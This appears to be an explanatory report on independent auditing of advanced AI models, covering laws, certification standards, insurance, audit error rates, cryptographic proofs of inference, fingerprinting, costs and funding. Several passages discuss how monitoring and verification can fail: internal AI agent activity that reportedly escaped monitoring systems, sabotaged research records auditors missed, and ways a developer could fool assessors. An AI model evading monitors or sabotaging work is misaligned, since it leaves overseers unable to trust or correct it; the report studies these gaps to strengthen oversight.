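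Congress may eventually replace these promises with a law. In June 2026, members of the House of Representatives published a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which includes a section on transparency and independent verification. A Senate bill, S. 3952, deals with voluntary standards, measurement methods and facilities for testing AI. If a federal standard became law, Illinois could accept compliance with it instead of with SB 315, provided that the state agency considered it equally strict. A weak federal law would therefore not automatically replace the Illinois audit under this provision, although Congress could override state laws directly.

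### Britain starts with the auditors' qualifications

In its roadmap, the UK government considered three ways to improve the quality of assurance. It could help to certify or register individual professionals, certify the processes that assessors use, or accredit whole firms. It chose to start with the professionals.

The roadmap's main reason was that the field is too young to certify testing methods or accredit whole firms. A standards body would have to decide which method for testing models is good before certifying it, and according to the roadmap, certification might imply a consensus that doesn't exist. A certified method is also hard to change when a better one comes along. Under the Common Criteria, an older certification scheme for cyber security products, approval took an average of six months to a year, and many firms stayed out because of the cost. Accrediting whole firms is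 difficult because their services vary too much for one set of requirements.

The government therefore decided to set up a consortium of professional bodies and other organisations. In its first year, the consortium is supposed to draft a voluntary code of ethics and work out which skills assessors need and what information they need from clients. Certification or registration would come later, probably beginning with auditors. Research for the roadmap found that assurance firms train their auditors themselves because useful outside courses are scarce and expensive.

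This is a reasonable order, but qualified people can still use poor methods. The 25 auditors in Shenoy, Zang and colleagues' trial caught only about half of the sabotaged research records, and a code of ethics would not have helped them catch more. An entrance exam would be more informative if candidates had to find flaws in models that the examiners already knew about, instead of describing how they would look for them.

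Tools need similar scrutiny. DSIT cites research by the World Privacy Forum, which found that 38% of the AI governance tools it examined mentioned, recommended or used measures that could themselves cause harm. A well-trained assessor could follow such a tool's instructions correctly and still reach a wrong conclusion.

### What a certificate of good process leaves out

Companies can get a certificate for their management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews they use to run their work. The main standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023. It requires a company to set objectives for its AI systems, assess their risks and effects, assign responsibility, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001.

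Under these standards, a national accreditation body examines the certifier, the certifier examines the company's management system, and the company examines its model. Only the company has to test the model, and it chooses the tests. The UK's accreditation service was piloting the accreditation of certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001 when the government published its roadmap.

A developer can therefore deserve its certificate even if the certificate provides little information about its model's capabilities. For example, two developers with the same certificate could test their models very differently. One gives its model ten attempts at a difficult cyber range with a large computing budget, and the other gives its model one attempt with a small budget. Both follow their written procedures, record the result and have a senior manager approve it. If both models fail, the first result is much better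 evidence that the model lacks the capability, but a customer who sees only the certificates can't tell which developer ran the more thorough test.

Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had received an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. In March 2026, METR's evaluator found that some activity by the company's internal AI agents never reached the systems meant to monitor it. The certificate and the finding are consistent, because the standard doesn't set a minimum for how much of the agents' activity a company must monitor. A relying party with a question about monitoring, or about what a model can do, therefore needs a report on that subject.

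A certificate of process still has some value. A company that keeps no record of its tests, or has nobody responsible for acting on the results, is unlikely to manage a dangerous model well. Records also help an assessor find out more quickly which model went through which test.

The AICPA, which represents American accountants, and the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC) offer a newer product that combines a SOC 2 security examination with certification to AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. According to Desai, whose own firm sells AI assurance, the product includes technical tests of the agents, repeated every quarter.

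Quarterly retesting makes a considerable difference to how long a result remains accurate. If a company makes material changes at random, at an average rate of r a month, and an assessor retests every T months, the share of days on which the latest result still describes the product is

(1 − e^(−rT))/(rT)

If a system changes once every two months, a yearly test covers the current version on about 17% of days and a quarterly test on about 52%. A customer who checks a quarterly certificate on a random day therefore has close to an even chance of reading about an older version.

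It also matters whether a test covers an agent or its underlying model. A certificate for an agent that answers a hospital's phone calls could show that the agent rarely reveals patients' records or gives forbidden advice. But the same model might be able to attack a company network if given other tools, and no test of the phone agent would reveal that. So AIUC-1 is better suited to businesses that deploy AI than to anyone who needs to know the limits of an advanced model.

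### Why insurers can't yet price the risk

Insurers could become the most demanding customers for audits, but many have first tried to limit their exposure to AI claims. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered optional clauses that let insurers exclude generative AI claims from general business liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion that applies to almost any use of AI.

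Others sell policies specifically for AI. Munich Re has covered AI systems that perform worse than promised since 2018, and the start-up Armilla began selling policies for AI failures through the Lloyd's of London market in 2025. Payouts under such policies can depend directly on an evaluation. Suppose a chatbot answers 95% of customers' questions correctly and the policy pays out if its score on a later test falls below 90%. If the test has 50 questions, an unchanged chatbot would trigger a payout by chance about 4% of the time. With 200 questions, that would happen about 0.1% of the time. The insurer and the policyholder therefore need to agree on the length of the test as well as the pass mark.

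This works for common and measurable faults. For rarer ones, an insurer estimates the expected loss from past claims:

expected loss per policy = claims per policy × average size of a claim

If 2,000 policies have led to 10 claims averaging $500,000, the expected loss is $2,500 per policy. But 10 claims are a small sample, and the 95% interval for the expected number of claims runs from about 5 to 18. The expected loss per policy could therefore be between about $1,200 and $4,600, even if the insurer knew the average claim size exactly. The insurer could go bankrupt if it based premiums on the lower figure, but might find no customers if it used the higher one.

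More years of data would make risk estimates more precise for car accidents or house fires, but AI products change while the claims come in. An insurer that collected claims on 2024's chatbots has learned little about agents that can run a company's computers in 2026. Public incident collections can't replace the missing claims data because they don't record how often people used the systems safely.

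Claims may also arrive together. An insurer with 1,000 independent policies, each with a 1% annual chance of a claim, can expect about 10 claims a year and will usually get between 4 and 17. If all 1,000 customers rely on the same model, and the only risk is a 1% annual chance that a shared flaw affects them all, the average is still 10 claims a year, but there would be none in most years and 1,000 in about one year out of a hundred. The insurer would need much more capital to cover the second group, or would have to set a low limit on payouts.

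An audit justifies a discount only if it identifies customers who will cost the insurer less. Suppose 10% of AI products have a serious flaw, and the expected yearly loss is $100,000 for a flawed product and $10,000 for a sound one. An insurer that cannot tell them apart expects to lose $19,000 per policy. The table shows what a clean audit would be worth under two audit methods that each pass 95% of sound products.

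| Share of flaws the method finds | Expected loss after a clean audit | Largest justified discount |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | $12,600 | $6,400 |
| 30% | $16,800 | $2,200 |

Both discounts are far smaller than the $300,000 that even a cheap AAL-1 audit of a developer might cost. The better audit would cover its cost only if the developer's clean result reduced premiums for at least 47 customers, and the weaker one would need about 137. Audits of widely used models are therefore the most promising for insurers, but a failure in one of those models would also produce many claims at once.

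For this calculation, insurers would need to know how often an audit method finds real flaws, but published trials measure this only for planted flaws. An insurer that gave the same discount for every certificate would encourage clients to buy the cheapest one. Until data on real flaws exist, an insurer can reasonably use an audit to decide whom to refuse cover or what to exclude from a policy, but a precise discount would mostly be guesswork.

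Insurance is also unlikely to create enough demand for tests of the most severe risks, such as AI-assisted pandemics. Insurers have no past cases to learn from, and a developer and its insurer would bear only a small part of the loss, so neither has a financial reason to pay for all the testing that would benefit the public.

### Should the law require audits before the methods are ready?

The case for mandates begins with people who can't protect themselves through what they buy. A hospital can refuse to use an unaudited model, but it has no such influence over a model that a criminal uses to attack it, because the developer earns nothing extra by reassuring a hospital that isn't its customer. DSIT found that voluntary demand for assurance is below its potential even among companies that use AI themselves. Representative Lori Trahan, quoted in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*,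 complained earlier in 2026 that "No independent auditors verify their safety claims". The accord may change that for six companies, but any of them could drop its promise without breaking a law.

A mandate can also give assessors access to evidence and repeat business, which are hard to get from voluntary clients. Illinois gives assessors a right to see the necessary evidence and gives clients a reason to return every year. Firms that expect steady work can hire and train people. Without it, they may never gain the experience that critics want them to have before audits become compulsory.

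Critics can reply that a deadline will produce signed audits even if those audits reveal little. By 2028 every large developer covered by the Illinois law will need an auditor, and firms with compliance experience will have good reason to offer the service. If developers and the public cannot tell a method that finds 75% of flaws from one that finds 30%, the cheaper method will probably win most of the contracts. The public likes quality marks, so many people will take "audited" to mean "safe", which makes the problem worse. Companies that have built departments around a weak procedure may also resist a better one.

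Each argument is right about a different kind of audit. Auditors can already check whether a developer ran the tests it described, reported its incidents and protected its model weights, and a law can reasonably require those checks now. With enough access, they can get most of the answers from records, interviews and repeated tests. It is much harder to establish that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and a law that required a yes-or-no opinion on this would force auditors to claim more than they know.

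Illinois mostly asks for the first kind of check, which makes the mandate easier to defend than its critics might expect. But a developer can comply fully while using tests that understate what its models can do. Legislators could reduce this problem by requiring the auditor to report how hard the developer tried to make each model succeed, including the computing budget, the number of attempts and whether the safeguards were off. An auditor could verify all of that in 2028 even if nobody had yet agreed on how much effort is enough.

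## What investment in methods would have to deliver

A hospital that relies on an assessor's clean report needs to know how often the assessor misses a flaw, whether another assessor would have agreed, and whether the model it uses is the one that passed. Assessors can rarely answer these questions today. Investment could change that if funders paid for specific results and could check whether they got them.

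### Six deliverables and how to test them

| Deliverable | What it gives the relying party | How a funder could tell that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Methods with known error rates | A clean result with a known meaning | Assessors publish the share of planted and natural flaws a method finds, and the share of sound models it passes |
| Reference tasks and models | Results that don't depend on who was hired | Different laboratories' scores for the same model fall within an agreed spread |
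| Private test sets | Scores that still separate models | A replacement is ready before the best model solves the old set |
| Secure access | Evidence about the real system | An assessor fully tests an unreleased model, and a hostile team fails to extract either side's secrets |
| Change detection | A conclusion that is still true | The detector catches changes that an independent team makes in secret |
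| Trained assessors | Somebody competent to do the work | Candidates find planted flaws under exam conditions |

Measuring error rates and comparing laboratories require a set of reference models, with several times as many sound models as flawed ones. AuditBench has many flawed models but no sound ones, so a funder could help a lot by paying for sound models. Brundage and colleagues want funders to pay for public analysis of audit quality, including whether auditors who see the same evidence reach similar conclusions.

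Private tests stop being useful when models can complete their hardest tasks. By METR's measure, the length of task that the best models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months, so a test whose hardest task is four times too long for today's best model will last about seven months. AISI took five months to build the Zero Energy test. A team working at that speed would have to start on its next test about two months after finishing the last one. If it made the hardest tasks ten times too long instead, the test would last about a year. But every current model would fail those tasks, so the builders could not tell whether the tasks were possible at all.

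Tests also become less useful when the answers leak. Brundage and colleagues recommend that developers promise not to look at, keep or train on test material without the auditor's consent. They also suggest adding canary data, strings of text that appear nowhere else. If a later model can complete one of these strings, it was probably trained on the test.

To test change detection, an independent team could secretly alter a running system, such as by swapping the model, rewriting its standing instructions or loosening a filter. If a detector catches all 29 of 29 changes, we can be 95% confident that its detection rate is above 90%. It must also raise few false alarms. A daily check with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise about 18 a year, and staff would soon ignore it.

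### Secure enclaves

An assessor can test a model inside a secure enclave when the developer doesn't want the model copied and the assessor doesn't want the developer to see the private tests. The enclave is a protected area of a chip that keeps its contents hidden even from the computer's owner. The developer loads the model into it and the assessor loads the questions. The chip then signs a statement, called an attestation, identifying the program it is running, and releases only the score.

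Brundage and colleagues describe a pilot that combined enclaves with PySyft, a software framework for confidential tests. The pilot used only a small language model, and the method needs to become much more efficient before it can handle a leading model.

Both sides also have to trust the hardware. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a consultancy's blog post, notes that the protections declared for Nvidia's H100 chip don't cover sophisticated physical attacks. This is a serious gap for an audit. The developer often controls the building where the chip is, so an enclave is better suited to protecting an honest developer's secrets than to catching a dishonest developer.

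### Zero-knowledge proofs

Outside evaluators currently have no way to confirm that the model they tested is the one customers get (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*). A zero-knowledge proof, which lets a developer prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data, could address this. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short code calculated from the model's weights that would no longer match if anyone changed them. For each reply, it can then calculate a proof that those weights produced the reply from the customer's prompt. If the developer published the commitment when the assessor ran the tests, later proofs would confirm that customers were getting the tested model.

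FlashProve has produced such proofs for Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters. On a single H100 GPU, FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second. A proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and anyone can check it in about 17 seconds. The system needs 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as ordinary use of the model.

At that speed, proving one 100-million-token run at The Last Ones would take an H100 about ten and a half days. FlashProve also works on windows of 1,024 tokens, far fewer than a hacking agent needs in its context. Solberg (2026) notes in *Sable* that, by default, a FlashProve proof checks only the single most likely next token. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but against a looser standard.

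Another problem is that computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the software and on how many requests they process together, so the same model may not give exactly the same answer twice. FlashProve therefore replaces the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. Solberg reports that this version's first choice of token differed from the original's in 6.8% of cases on one set of text and 9.4% on another. A developer would have to give customers the whole-number version, and the assessor would have to test that version too.

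Solberg's own system, Sable, covers complete replies and has worked on models with about 32 billion parameters. Proving a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents and takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, so about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights. For now, the system suits only open models.

Assessors can avoid most of the computation by asking for proofs of only a random sample of requests. If a company secretly sends 1% of requests to a cheaper model, 300 randomly chosen requests have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. FlashProve could process 300 requests of 1,024 tokens in about 47 minutes on one H100. The company must not know in advance which requests the assessor will choose, and each proof has to cover enough of the reply to expose a substitute model that often picks the same words as the original.

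Faster proofs give weaker guarantees. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that records a commitment to the whole calculation in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals only the values along one path through the network. An older system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove an entire calculation by a 7-billion-parameter model. The faster method exposes some of the model's weights each time, and checking a single path can miss a change elsewhere in the network.

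Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. Proofs about training would matter more for this than proofs about replies. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) timed proofs of training for models of up to 13 billion parameters. For a 512-token sample, the operations it covers took 15.7 seconds to prove on the smallest model and 130.6 seconds on the largest. Developers train leading models on trillions of tokens, so a proof of a full training run is still far off. At Sable's overhead of at least 41 times, proving a $100 million training run would cost more than $4 billion.

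When a relying party has proof that a particular model wrote a reply, the value of that proof depends on how well the assessor tested the model. Even a perfect proof is no evidence that the model is safe or that its testers tried hard enough.

### Model fingerprints and computing records

Fingerprinting is a cheaper way to notice that a model has changed. An assessor sends the model a fixed set of prompts many times, records how often each answer appears, and repeats the exercise later. This requires only an ordinary account, so it works for models of any size. But small changes take many repetitions to detect. If an update reduced the frequency of one answer from 60% to 50%, the assessor would need about 385 repetitions before the update and another 385 after it to have an 80% chance of noticing.

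Brundage and colleagues write that fingerprints may reveal significant changes to a model's weights, but that researchers don't yet understand their limits well. Few researchers have studied whether fingerprints can detect new standing instructions or altered filters, which are among the easiest things for a developer to change and can invalidate a conclusion just as a new model can. A developer that wanted to deceive the assessor could also recognise the fixed prompts and send them to the old model, so the assessor should vary the prompts and use accounts the developer doesn't know about.

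Computing records address a different worry, that the developer has a model it hasn't disclosed to the auditor. The auditor multiplies the number of chips by the hours available, subtracts the use the company can explain, and asks about the rest. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and it can explain 95% of a year's capacity. The unexplained 5% amounts to about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, enough to train a model above the threshold in the Illinois law. The records therefore have to be almost complete, and they don't help with chips the auditor doesn't know about.

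Brundage and colleagues don't consider the two highest AI Assurance Levels feasible yet, and they count better computing records among their research priorities. They propose a data diode, hardware that lets information out of a data centre but not in, which could continuously report whether the chips were running an audited model or training a new one. They also recommend simpler measures that need no new technology, such as rewarding whistleblowers and dividing the most sensitive information among several carefully vetted auditors.

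### What evaluations cost

Model runs are fairly cheap. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a median cost of about $800 to run one AI agent through eight benchmarks. According to *EarlyEval* (2026), one pass through SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, costs several hundred dollars, and a version with images costs more than $2,200 for the most expensive model. *ResearchGym* (2026), a test of AI research skills, costs about $300 in model fees plus about $360 in GPU time. A typical successful run at Zero Energy cost a few hundred dollars.

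People cost much more. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* reports that AVERI, the non-profit led by Brundage, wants $13 million to fund 14 staff for two years. That is about $464,000 per person per year, which may include overheads. Timing three experts on a 40-hour task costs $18,000 at $150 an hour, the higher of the two rates METR has paid programmers in its productivity trials.

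These prices are enough to roughly estimate the yearly budget of an assessor that examines six model releases in four risk areas, such as hacking, biology, sabotage and AI research. The quantities are assumptions, and testers, test builders and method researchers are counted as separate people.

| Item | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Testing teams | Six people for each risk area | $11.1 million |
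| New private tests | One a year for each area, built by five people in five months | $3.9 million |
| Trial with human participants | One, at the cost of Active Site's biology trial | $1.9 million |
| Measuring the methods' error rates | Four people | $1.9 million |
| Expert baselines | Twenty 40-hour tasks for each area, three experts per task | $1.4 million |
| Model runs | 250 runs at $200 for each of the 24 assessments | $1.2 million |
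| Total | | $21.4 million |

Salaries and overheads for testers, test builders and method researchers make up about 79% of the total, and model runs about 6%. Staff would still be the largest cost if each person cost half as much, or if model runs cost ten times as much.

Cheaper testing methods can therefore save only a little. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) shows that running a well-chosen fifth of SWE-bench Verified cut the cost for one model from $225 to $47, with a score error of 0.8 percentage points. The same saving on all the model runs in the budget would reduce the total by about 4%. A small selection of tasks is also riskier when evaluators are looking for dangerous skills, because it may leave out the only task that would have revealed one. In that study, the methods that best estimated the overall score were not the ones that found failures soonest.

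### Cheaper models and longer tasks

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of research by Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, answering PhD-level science questions with 75% accuracy cost about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost $0.0004.

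Assessors benefit less than this suggests, because the figures describe the cheapest model that can reach an old score, while assessors have to test the newest model at its own price. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium when a level of performance is new, which is when assessors need it. They also warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what people pay for AI. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of running SWE-bench Verified had stayed roughly constant on average but had risen to thousands of dollars for some models.

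Tasks also have to get longer to keep up with the models. If the longest task the best models can finish doubles in length every 3.6 months, it grows about tenfold in a year. Suppose the cost of a run rises in proportion to task length and the price of computing falls 13-fold over the same year. A run at the limit of the models' ability would then cost about three-quarters of what it did a year earlier, because longer tasks would offset nearly all of the price drop.

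Human experts don't get 13 times cheaper. If the baseline tasks in the budget became ten times as long, the cost of timing people on them would rise from $1.4 million to about $14 million a year, more than the cost of the testing teams. Each task would take an expert 400 hours, or about ten working weeks, and few would agree to do it. METR has already estimated how long people would take on most of its long tasks instead of timing them. Assessors will probably have to do the same, or divide long projects into stages and time people on a random selection. Either choice makes the scale less certain for the longest tasks, which test the most worrying capabilities.

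### Too few assessors

The budget pays for about 36 full-time testers, builders and researchers. Roughly 12,500 people work in AI assurance in Britain, but few of them can test an advanced model for dangerous skills. The UK government reports that assurance firms have trouble finding staff with the full range of skills, which can include machine learning, law and knowledge of technical standards. *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), a post by the British technology trade association techUK, adds that the field lacks an agreed list of competencies, clear career paths and a professional body.

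Chiodo, the mathematician who audits AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role's work. By this standard, an auditor without a reinforcement learning specialist could not judge a large part of how a modern model was made, and developers compete to hire the same specialists.

An assessor doesn't have to employ all of them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that large accounting or consulting firms work with small testing organisations, under a lead auditor responsible for the whole conclusion. They also want to train academic researchers, including graduate students, many of whom already have the technical skills. Their proposed accreditation scheme would have several grades and separate endorsements for specialities such as biosecurity. People without accreditation could still do limited technical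 work.

Training takes time, so funding adds few assessors in the year it is spent. If a quarter of the 36 also left each year to work for developers, the assessor would have to find nine replacements a year just to stay the same size. A funder should therefore track how many people pass a practical exam and are still assessors two years later, rather than how many attended a course.

### What an audit is worth

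An audit prevents a loss when it finds a real flaw and the developer fixes it. It causes a loss when it raises a false alarm, for example by delaying the release of a sound model. Leaving out the audit's own price, its value is

value = P(flaw) × sensitivity × share fixed × loss − P(no flaw) × (1 − specificity) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of a flaw that would cause $50 million in losses, and an audit finds 75% of such flaws. The audit also flags 5% of sound models, and each false alarm costs $10 million. If the developer fixes every flaw the audit finds, the audit prevents an expected $3.75 million in losses and its false alarms cost an expected $0.45 million, so it is worth up to $3.3 million. If it found only 30% of such flaws, it would be worth about $1 million.

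A buyer who doesn't know the sensitivity can't tell which of these figures applies. At $2 million, the better audit would be a bargain, but the weaker one would waste about half the money. The AuditBench averages of 22% and 51% leave almost as much doubt, since they correspond to about $0.7 million and $2.1 million.

This also gives a dollar value for measuring error rates. Suppose a buyer thinks a $2 million method is equally likely to find 75% or 30% of flaws. Without further information, the buyer would pay for it, because its average value is about $2.2 million. A buyer who knew that the method found only 30% would decline it and save $950,000. Since there is a 50% chance of this, knowing the sensitivity is worth an average of $475,000 per audit. At six audits a year, that is almost $2.9 million, compared with the $1.9 million budgeted for measuring the methods.

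An audit is worth little if nobody fixes the flaws it finds. The Belfer Center researchers found adequate public responses to only 14% of significant findings, although developers may have acted on more without announcing it. If developers fixed just 14%, the better audit would be worth $75,000, and the weaker one's false alarms would cost more than its discoveries saved.

### What firms will fund and what they won't

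A developer pays for an audit according to its own potential loss. If it would bear $10 million of the $50 million loss and the public the rest, even the better audit is worth only $300,000 to the developer, just enough to cover the cheapest AAL-1 audit. The rest of the demand has to come from a law, an insurer or a large customer.

Assessors will invest in what they can sell, such as testing teams, software that speeds up their work, and private tasks that competitors don't have. In the budget, testing teams and model runs come to about $12.3 million, or roughly $2 million per release. Clients might pay for this work if they wanted audits.

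The remaining $9 million or so pays for new tests, expert baselines, the human trial and the measurement of error rates, all of which would be useful to every assessor. A firm that published a library of sound reference models would be giving its competitors a free tool, and one that found its own method had a sensitivity of 30% would have good reason not to publish the result. Without outside money, each assessor will either pay for its own version or do without. If four assessors each spent $9 million a year on separate versions, the total would be $36 million. Some duplication is useful, because a leak of a single shared test would affect every assessor, but they don't need four sets of expert baselines for the same tasks.

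Proficiency tests could measure how well firms' methods work without requiring firms to reveal them. A public laboratory could run the tests and publish only how many models each firm judged correctly. Firms with good methods would want to take part, and buyers could consider why others had refused.

Some resources that benefit the whole field cost little. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, describes a $63,000 grant to the EvalEval Coalition, a 400-member group that created a common format for evaluation results. The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, has adopted the format, and the grant pays for a public dashboard where people can compare results. Epoch AI has also started an initiative to audit benchmarks, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. A corrected answer key benefits everyone who uses the benchmark, so no single user has much reason to pay for the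 correction.

### The money so far

AVERI had raised $7.5 million of its $13 million target when it launched in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Its donors include employees of leading AI companies. It plans pilot audits, but Brundage describes it as closer to a think tank than an audit firm. Its money will therefore go towards showing how audits could work, and other organisations will have to carry out most audits.

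The UK government has set up an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund for new ways to identify and address the risks of highly capable systems. It is the public programme closest to the deliverables above, but at roughly $15 million, it is smaller than one year of the illustrative budget. The government forecasts an £18.8 billion assurance market by 2035, which would need methods that this fund could only begin to develop. techUK reports that AISI and the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, are also behind a new AI Centre for Measurement. A measurement institute would be well suited to hosting reference models, because it has experience comparing laboratories and doesn't compete with them for clients.

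Larger sums go to related research. AISI says that its Alignment Project has £27 million from governments, companies and foundations, and has awarded 60 grants. The project studies how to make AI systems follow human intentions, not how often auditors miss flaws. Oregon State University's *2026 Science of Trustworthy AI Grant* describes a call for proposals from the foundation Schmidt Sciences. Measurement is one of the call's three aims, and another is research on why models learn the wrong goals. Adding up the budgets of all such programmes would greatly overstate the money available for audit methods.

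Government institutes contribute more than these grants suggest, because they build tests and run them on the newest models. Their results are useful to everyone, including private assessors. But an institute could lose its early access to models, which depends on a few developers, or its budget, which depends on ministers. Founders Pledge warns that political support for Britain's AI safety institutions has weakened. If several countries kept copies of a reference library, it would survive the closure of any one institute.

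### Could better testing make things worse?

Money for testing may also lend credibility to development that ought to stop. A developer with an independent auditor may find it easier to win customers and resist regulation, even if the auditor's method detects few of the system's flaws. Auditors whose income depends on new releases would have little reason to recommend fewer of them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law quoted by Krywko, calls placing auditors alongside a developer's staff "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

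This danger is greater when the audit method is weaker. With the 10% chance of a flaw used above, a clean result from a method that finds 30% of flaws lowers the chance to 7.6%. If the developer's new badge then led customers to use the model a third more in situations where the flaw could cause harm, the expected harm would be as high as without the audit, and any larger increase in use would make it higher. With a method that finds 75% of flaws, such use would have to grow to about three and a half times its original level to cancel the benefit.

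Brundage and colleagues want far more auditing, but they share part of this concern. They warn that almost everyone would be worse off if companies received broad protection from lawsuits in exchange for shallow audits by unqualified auditors.

Refusing to fund better methods would not remove the danger, because developers will be able to call themselves audited whether or not anyone has measured how well the methods work. Illinois will require audits from 2028, and the companies that signed the White House accord have promised to hire auditors by the end of December 2026. Critics who want development to slow down also need evidence that particular models are dangerous, and AISI's results at Zero Energy are an example of what good tests can provide.

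The objection is much stronger against money for audits that cannot affect a release. A funder could reduce that risk by attaching two conditions to any grant that involves a developer. The developer would have to state before testing which results would make it delay or restrict the model, and the assessor would be free to publish whether the developer kept its word.
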